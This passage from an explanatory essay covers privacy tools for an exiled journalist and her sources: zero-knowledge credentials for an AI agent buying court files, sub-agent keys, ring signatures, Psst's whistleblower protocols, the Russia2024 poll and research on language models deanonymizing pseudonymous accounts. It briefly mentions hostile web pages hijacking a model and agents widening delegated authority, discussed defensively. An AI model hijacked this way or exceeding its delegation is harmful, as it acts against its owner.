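| Proof of execution (Sable) | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens | Whoever says that these weights passed the tests |

The last method needs the least trust, but both proof systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. In Solberg's tests, the two versions chose the same next token only 86.3% of the time. A laboratory would have to test the whole-number version, because results for the original might not apply to it. Even if a hostile web page hijacks the model, the proof will still be valid, because the model did produce the reply.

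Claims about software can also identify the person running it. If the journalist sets up her agent to follow three particular ministers, a hash of its settings may be unique to her. She could instead prove only that the hash is on an approved list, but she would then have to use unmodified software, and whoever kept the list would decide which agents people may run.

### A reporter's agent buys a court file

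Suppose the archive sells files only to reporters. The journalist has a credential from her press union and another from a payment company, the second of which contains a hidden balance of €40. She has given her agent a narrower credential that lets it buy court records until Friday, so the agent doesn't hold the secret behind her union membership.

1. The archive's agent sends a price of €12, a random number and a list of 30 press bodies that it recognises.
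2. Her agent proves in zero knowledge that one of the 30 vouches for its owner, that this owner authorised its key to buy court records, and that the authority is current and not cancelled. It also proves that the same owner's balance will not be negative after the payment. Without the words "same owner", two people could combine credentials that neither could use alone.
3. The archive checks the proof with a fixed program, since someone might talk its language model into accepting a bad one.
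4. The payment company makes sure that nobody has already spent this credential, pays the archive and issues a new one with a hidden balance of €28. It learns that the archive has earned €12, but not from which customer.

Nobody seems to have built this exact combination, but the most complicated part looks practical. *PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes credentials that a holder can pass on in a restricted form. A verifier can check a chain of delegations of any length with one 7.3-kilobyte proof in about 36 milliseconds. A version intended to resist quantum computers uses a 158-kilobyte proof and needs about a second for each delegation. The verifier still sees which authority issued the first credential, so hiding the press union among the 30 would require an additional proof.

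The archive still learns quite a lot:

- One of the 30 press bodies vouches for the buyer.
- The buyer wanted this file, at this time, and had authority and money for it.
- The agent has certain habits and, unless Tor hides it, a network address.
- If the proof includes a nullifier, the archive also learns which of its other sales went to the same owner.

The file may reveal the most about its buyer. If only one exiled reporter writes about that court, her old government could use the archive's sales records to guess that she bought the file. The archive also relies on the press bodies to decide honestly who is a reporter.

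Her delegation could also become evidence. If police seized the computer running the agent, they might find her signed statement authorising the purchases. With PCC, the agent needs to keep only a proof of the delegation, which is safer.

### Copies, sub-agents and stolen keys

If the journalist ran ten copies of her agent with the same key, the archive would see one agent. Any limit on that key would apply to all ten copies combined. But a thief who broke into one copy could impersonate them all, and the journalist couldn't cancel that copy without stopping the other nine. The archive also couldn't tell from its log which copy had caused a problem.

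It is safer to give each sub-agent its own key, with less authority and an early expiry. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) requires authority to shrink as it passes down a chain of agents. Hasbini would check each sub-agent's authority against the owner's original statement, in case a hijacked agent in the middle has widened it. Neither rule stops sub-agents from overspending together. An agent with €40 could give ten sub-agents a limit of €30 each, and they could spend €300 in total even though each limit is smaller than the agent's own. The agent has to divide its balance instead, for example into four credentials of €10.

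Cancelling access is harder when several agents share a helper agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access after one owner cancels if another valid authorisation still leads to it.

Someone who steals a sub-agent's key could also use it to blame somebody else. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied records of which agent gave work to which. If only the sub-agent's side signs the record, the thief can claim that the journalist's agent ordered a fraud. Liu and Yu therefore require both sides to sign when the agents run on different companies' systems. Their software rejected a false claim made with only the sub-agent's key, and the signed records added about 42 milliseconds to a task that otherwise took 771. A thief with both keys could still forge the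 record.

These records help investigators because they name the company that runs each agent, but a hostile government could use them in the same way. The credentials proposed by Wang, Zheng and colleagues hide the chain of agents even from the last agent in it. That would protect a source whose agent had passed on a request, but after a fraud the victim might be unable to find out which agent was responsible.

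## Whistleblowers, sources and opposition polls

Many of the exiled journalist's sources take bigger risks than she does because they still live under the government she writes about. A source has to convince her that they are an insider, but anything that identifies them to her could also identify them to the police. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman illustrate this problem with the example of Bob, a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades.

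An ordinary digital signature would name Bob. If he sends the story unsigned through an anonymous relay, the journalist has no reason to think it came from a minister. Cryptographers already had group signatures, which show that some member of a group signed. But the ministers would have to set up the group together, and its manager, whom the prime minister might well control, could reveal Bob.

### Signing as one of several

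A ring signature needs no manager. Bob chooses the people he wants to hide among, looks up their public keys and signs the message himself. His colleagues don't have to agree to be included, and may never find out that they were.

Suppose three ministers have public exponents 3, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 33. (Real ministers would each have their own modulus.) Bob's public exponent is 3 and his private exponent is 7, like the bank's in Chaum's scheme. His message hashes to 20. In a simplified version, a valid signature is a list of three numbers that add up to 20 after the journalist raises each one to the matching minister's public exponent.

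1. Bob picks random numbers for his two colleagues, say 2 and 5. 2⁷ leaves 29 and 5⁹ leaves 20, and together they make 49, which leaves 16.
2. He needs 4 more to reach 20, so he looks for a number whose cube leaves 4. His private exponent gives him the answer, because 4⁷ leaves 16.
3. He sends the message with the numbers 16, 2 and 5. The journalist gets 4, 29 and 20 from them, which add up to 53. This leaves 20, so she accepts.

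Either colleague could have produced the same list by choosing the other two numbers at random and solving for their own. An outsider could fill in two numbers but could not solve for the last. Plain addition is too weak for real use, since a forger can use a known method to write any number as a sum of nine cubes. Rivest and colleagues instead encrypt a running total after each member and require the last value to equal the first, so the values form a ring.

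Even someone who later obtained every minister's private key couldn't tell who had signed, a protection that nullifiers don't offer. But the journalist can't tell whether two leaks came from one minister or two.

The journalist can publish the signature so that her readers can check it, but the prime minister can check it too. Bob could keep the signature from convincing anyone but her by adding her public key to the ring. She would know that she hadn't written the message, but she couldn't prove that to anyone else. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* presents a scheme with the same aim.

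Ring signatures work only if everyone in the ring has a public key that the journalist can look up. Many software developers have one, but most nurses and accountants don't.

### Proving employment behind the employer's back

In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers act together, on ways to prove employment without such keys. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer on the project, describes three of these methods.

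The first uses the office network. Large organisations have known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can detect when a visitor connects from inside one. But the employer can see which sites its staff visit, so the lab used domain fronting, in which the connection appears to go to a popular website and a relay passes it on to Psst. Psst then signs a statement that an anonymous user was recently on that company's network, and the employee can show that statement later.

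Office visitors can pass this check too, and small firms rarely have their own address blocks. Trapp thinks that outsiders are unlikely to pose as insiders at big technology companies, universities or government agencies, and that lawyers and journalists would filter out reports from any who did. Some employers also decrypt all traffic on work computers, which would reveal the real destination, and Google and Amazon stopped supporting domain fronting in 2018.

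The second method relies on sites such as LinkedIn, which have already verified many people's work email addresses. The lab built a browser extension with TLSNotary, which, like zkTLS, proves what a website sent. The extension lets an employee prove that LinkedIn has verified her address at the company without revealing her name. It also works for former employees who verified the address before they left.

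The third method uses the signature that a company's mail server adds to outgoing email to combat spam. A signed email doesn't prove much by itself, since anyone who received it could show it. The lab's tool therefore gives the employee a random grocery list, which she emails from her work address to her personal one. If her employer sees the email, it looks like a shopping reminder. She then uploads the email, and a server checks the signature and the list.

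However, the uploaded email contains her work address, which probably includes her name, so she has to trust the server not to keep it. A zero-knowledge proof of the mail server's signature would be safer. An employer that got hold of the list could also search its own mail archive for the uploaded email.

### Sealing a report until a colleague files another

Suppose an accountant has found false invoices but doesn't want to be the only one to complain. The lab's Rendezvous Protocol keeps her report sealed until a colleague files a similar one.

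1. She labels the report with the company and an issue, such as "fraud". Her computer encrypts it so that only the recipient, perhaps Psst or a newspaper, can read it.
2. Her computer splits the encrypted report into fragments, in much the same way as Shamir's method splits a key, and sends them to servers run by different organisations, along with her proof of employment.
3. When a colleague files a report with the same labels, each server sends its fragments of both reports to the recipient.
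4. Once enough servers have done so, the recipient puts the reports together and decrypts them.

If the servers colluded, they could assemble the report early, but they couldn't read it without the recipient's key. A court could order Psst to hand over its key, but Psst wouldn't have the fragments.

The lab also explored running the matching in enclaves, so that even a server's owner couldn't inspect or change it. Trapp suggests combining chips from several makers, because some chips have had security flaws. The lab has published prototypes of the employment checks and the Rendezvous Protocol, but says only that it explored the enclaves.

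The servers compare only labels, so two people who choose "fraud" match even if they have seen unrelated frauds, while "fraud" and "accounting" don't match. Two reports are also worth more than one only if they come from different people, but an employee could pass the network check twice, and Trapp doesn't explain how the servers would detect this. A manager who suspected that somebody had complained could file a matching report as bait. The manager still couldn't read the accountant's report, but would learn who she was if Psst introduced them.

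People accused by whistleblowers also need protection, since two colleagues with a grudge can file matching reports as easily as two honest witnesses can. Lawyers or journalists help by reading the reports before publication. A person defamed by a newspaper can sue it even if nobody can identify the source.

Ed Pierson, a Boeing whistleblower on Psst's board, thinks putting employees in touch with one another could have exposed the 737 MAX's problems sooner. But waiting for a match can also be dangerous. An engineer who is the only person to know about a dangerous fault shouldn't leave the report in a safe to wait for a match.

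### A poll of Russian passport holders

Opposition movements also need to show that many people agree with them, because one critic is easy to dismiss. During Russia's presidential election in March 2024, the exiled opposition activist Mark Feygin launched Russia2024, an app for casting anonymous protest votes. It used Freedom Tool, software from the Kyiv company Rarilabs and its Rarimo project.

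People downloaded the app 15,000 times in 12 hours before it was shut down, according to Decential's *Banned Blockchain-Powered Polling App Launches Referendum to Challenge Putin’s Election*. Apple temporarily removed it from its store after the Kremlin complained, according to The Next Web's *Pussy Riot lawyer launches blockchain-based poll to challenge legitimacy of Russian elections* (2024). The app returned in May with a referendum on whether Vladimir Putin's victory was legitimate.

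A voter scanned the chip in their passport with a phone. According to Rarimo's *Passport ZK Circuits* (2024), the phone proved that the passport hadn't expired and that its holder was at least 18, and revealed which country had issued it. The voter then registered by publishing a commitment to two numbers, a secret and a nullifier. When the voter cast a ballot, the phone proved that it held the numbers behind one of the published commitments, without revealing which one, and submitted a hash of the nullifier. The program that counted the votes on a public blockchain rejected any hash that had already been used, as Halborn's *Voting Contracts Security Assessment* (2024) confirms.

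Rarimo's *Voting Contracts* (2024) puts the chance of matching a vote to the right person at 1 in N, where N is the number of people registered. This protects voters well in an ordinary election but less well in a protest poll. If 98% of the poll's participants call an election illegitimate, police who know that someone took part can guess how that person voted.

### Who could tell that someone had taken part

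The nullifier stopped people from voting twice with one registration, but the organisers also had to stop them from registering the same passport twice. They could have published a hash of the government's signature on each passport, but *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications* points out that a government with copies of those signatures could hash them and identify everyone on the list.

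Lasha Antadze, Freedom Tool's co-founder, writes that the Russian version used an external signer, which adds a secret the government doesn't have. The government could still identify voters if it obtained that secret. It could also check people one at a time by submitting a person's passport data and seeing whether the system rejected it as a duplicate.

*Blockchain voting from Iranians Vote and Freedom Tool* (Harris, 2024) reports that, according to Rarimo in August, the software lets every passport register repeatedly and removes duplicate votes at the end. A test registration therefore reveals nothing. But the organisers have to decide which duplicate to count. If the first vote counts, a government with copies of people's passport data could try to vote before they do, and if the last vote counts, it could try to overwrite their votes.

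Rarimo also told Harris that passport data never leaves the phone or passes through a server. That is hard to reconcile with Rarimo's *passport identity provider* documentation, which describes a server that receives the passport's signed security data and issues a voting credential. This data contains hashes and the government's signature rather than a readable name, but Russia could match it to its own passport records. Halborn (2024) tested the app before the relaunch and found no sensitive data in the requests it monitored. The app may have worked differently by then, or the testers may not have considered a signature sensitive.

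App stores also know who downloads an app, and a Russian internet provider might have seen a phone contacting servers with "freedomtool" in their names, unless the voter used a VPN. The May version let several people vote on one phone, so a cautious voter could avoid installing the app by using a friend's phone, but would have to trust that friend.

Halborn also found that someone who reported a passport lost, replaced it and later recovered it could vote with both passports. Rarimo accepted this risk because the fix, checking passport numbers against police records, would have revealed the voters to the police. Rarimo acknowledges that someone could also vote with a stolen or borrowed passport.

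Antadze says that 40,000 people took part in the referendum and calls it Russia's largest protest gathering since 2021. About 34.6 million Russians had a valid passport, according to cryptonewz's *Exiled Russian Opposition Leader Launches Blockchain-Based Referendum on Vladimir Putin’s Election Win* (2024), so roughly one in 900 of them voted. The turnout shows that many people would take a risk to register their dissent, but it doesn't show what most Russians thought, because the voters were self-selected.

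Antadze suggests stopping a government from stuffing such a poll with passports for invented people by comparing the voter's face with the passport photo, or by building a private record of each person's participation over time. The face check wouldn't stop a real official with a false passport. The participation record would make last-minute fakes less useful but put new voters at a disadvantage.

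### Five people who knew

Unlike a voter among forty thousand, a whistleblower may have only a handful of colleagues to hide among. If the accountant is one of five people in her office, a ring signature leaves her employer with a one-in-five chance of guessing who signed. She could include all 400 employees in the ring, but that won't help if only those five had access to the invoices.

The employer can narrow the five down further. Perhaps two were on holiday when somebody copied the files, and another left the company before the latest invoice. A second report makes the accusation more credible, but it also means two of the five are whistleblowers, so each is now 40% likely to be one. An employer who doesn't care about fairness could dismiss all five.

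Timing can also help identify the accountant if she files her report a minute after proving her employment. zkSecurity left such timing attacks out of its audit of another passport-proof system. The accountant can wait a few days between the two steps, and she should connect through Tor from somewhere other than work, since a network address helped convict Shi Tao.

### Language models that recognise people

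What a person writes can also identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could match pseudonymous accounts to named people or to other accounts.

In most tests, they used people whose identities they already knew, such as users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then checked whether the models could match the profiles again. In other tests, they split one Reddit user's comments into two profiles and asked the models to match them. The models could decline to guess. Recall is the share of people they matched correctly, and precision is the share of their guesses that were right.

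| Test | People | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News user to real name, using web search | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientist to real name, using web search | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profile to one of 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, among 10,000 profiles | 5,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Reddit user's comments in one film community to those in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

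An older method that doesn't use language models had 0.1% recall in the LinkedIn test. Each web search cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have found many of the same people, but might have taken hours for each.

People who had once linked their accounts weren't trying hard to hide, so recall would probably be lower for a careful dissident. The matching tests also always included the right answer among the candidates, which the police can't count on. Suppose the police have 1,000 anonymous accounts, and 100 of them belong to people in their files. In the LinkedIn test, the models made roughly one wrong guess per 200 people. At that rate, the police would get about 45 correct names and five wrong ones. A government that needs only a reason to question someone might accept those errors.

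People are easier to identify when they have written more. In the film test, at 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A short tip is therefore much safer than a long-running anonymous blog. Identification is also easier when there are fewer suspects. When Lermen and colleagues cut the pool of Hacker News accounts from 89,000 to 1,000, recall at 90% precision rose from 55% to 68%. An employer with 400 staff and years of their emails would have an even shorter list and plenty of writing to compare. Stronger models have appeared since these tests.

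### When the AI provider has the first draft

The accountant might ask a chatbot to rewrite her report in a neutral style. That would disguise her phrasing, but the models in these tests also used facts such as people's jobs and interests, which rewriting leaves in place.

It also gives the AI company a copy of the report before the newspaper gets one. If the company keeps logs, it may have both versions, the time, her network address and the account she pays for. After publication, an investigator with a court order could have the company search its logs for the same sentences, and could identify her that way without breaking her ring signature.

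Removing customers' names from the logs wouldn't be enough. The 33 scientists in the table had talked to an AI interviewer, and Anthropic had partly redacted the transcripts before publishing them. The model still appeared to identify nine of the scientists, although Lermen and colleagues had to check those matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them.

Deleting a conversation may not help either. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. This obligation lasted until September.

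An agent can leave a fuller record than a chatbot, because its log may also show which files it opened and which sites it visited. If the accountant's agent collects the invoices, writes the report and files it with Psst, one log could record all three steps. An anonymous token would hide her name from the sites, but not from a provider that knows whose agent it is.

A whistleblower's safest option is to run an open-weight model on her own computer, with no connection to her employer. If she needs a stronger model, a provider could accept anonymous payment and run the model in an enclave that its staff can't read. She should still leave out every detail the journalist doesn't need.

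### Press cards that work without a name

Websites and AI companies could protect journalists by accepting an anonymous press credential instead of a passport, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

Governments are poor issuers for this purpose. Belarus withdrew accreditation from many reporters working for foreign media during the protests of August 2020. Democratic governments also use access as leverage. In October 2025 most major US news organisations gave up their Pentagon press passes rather than accept new restrictions on reporting.

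Press unions and newsrooms would be better issuers, and unions in many countries already issue the International Federation of Journalists' press card. But a union may reject a blogger who has never earned money from reporting, and a government can ban the union or demand its membership list. A site should accept issuers in several countries and let the credential hide which one signed it. Some of these issuers should be willing to judge people by their published work instead of their employer. The accountant still wouldn't qualify, because she is a source and not a reporter.

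A company that scrapes websites might set up a fake news outlet to get these credentials and avoid download limits. A modest limit on each credential would contain the damage.

The other kind of impostor wants to reach sources. In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press journalist to send a link containing tracking software to a teenager suspected of making bomb threats against a school. A secret police officer could do the same to a dissident. An anonymous press credential would make the approach more convincing, since the dissident couldn't look up the reporter's name. A reporter who contacts a source should therefore prove which newsroom they work for, and usually who they are. Anonymity is better suited to reading an archive, where nobody has to trust the reader with a secret.

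An exemption for journalists can also expose the people who use it. If the archive waives its passport check only for people with press credentials, a government that sees someone get in without a passport knows they are probably a reporter. The exiled journalist would be harder to pick out if anyone, including students and lawyers, could use the same anonymous route, with a low limit for newcomers.
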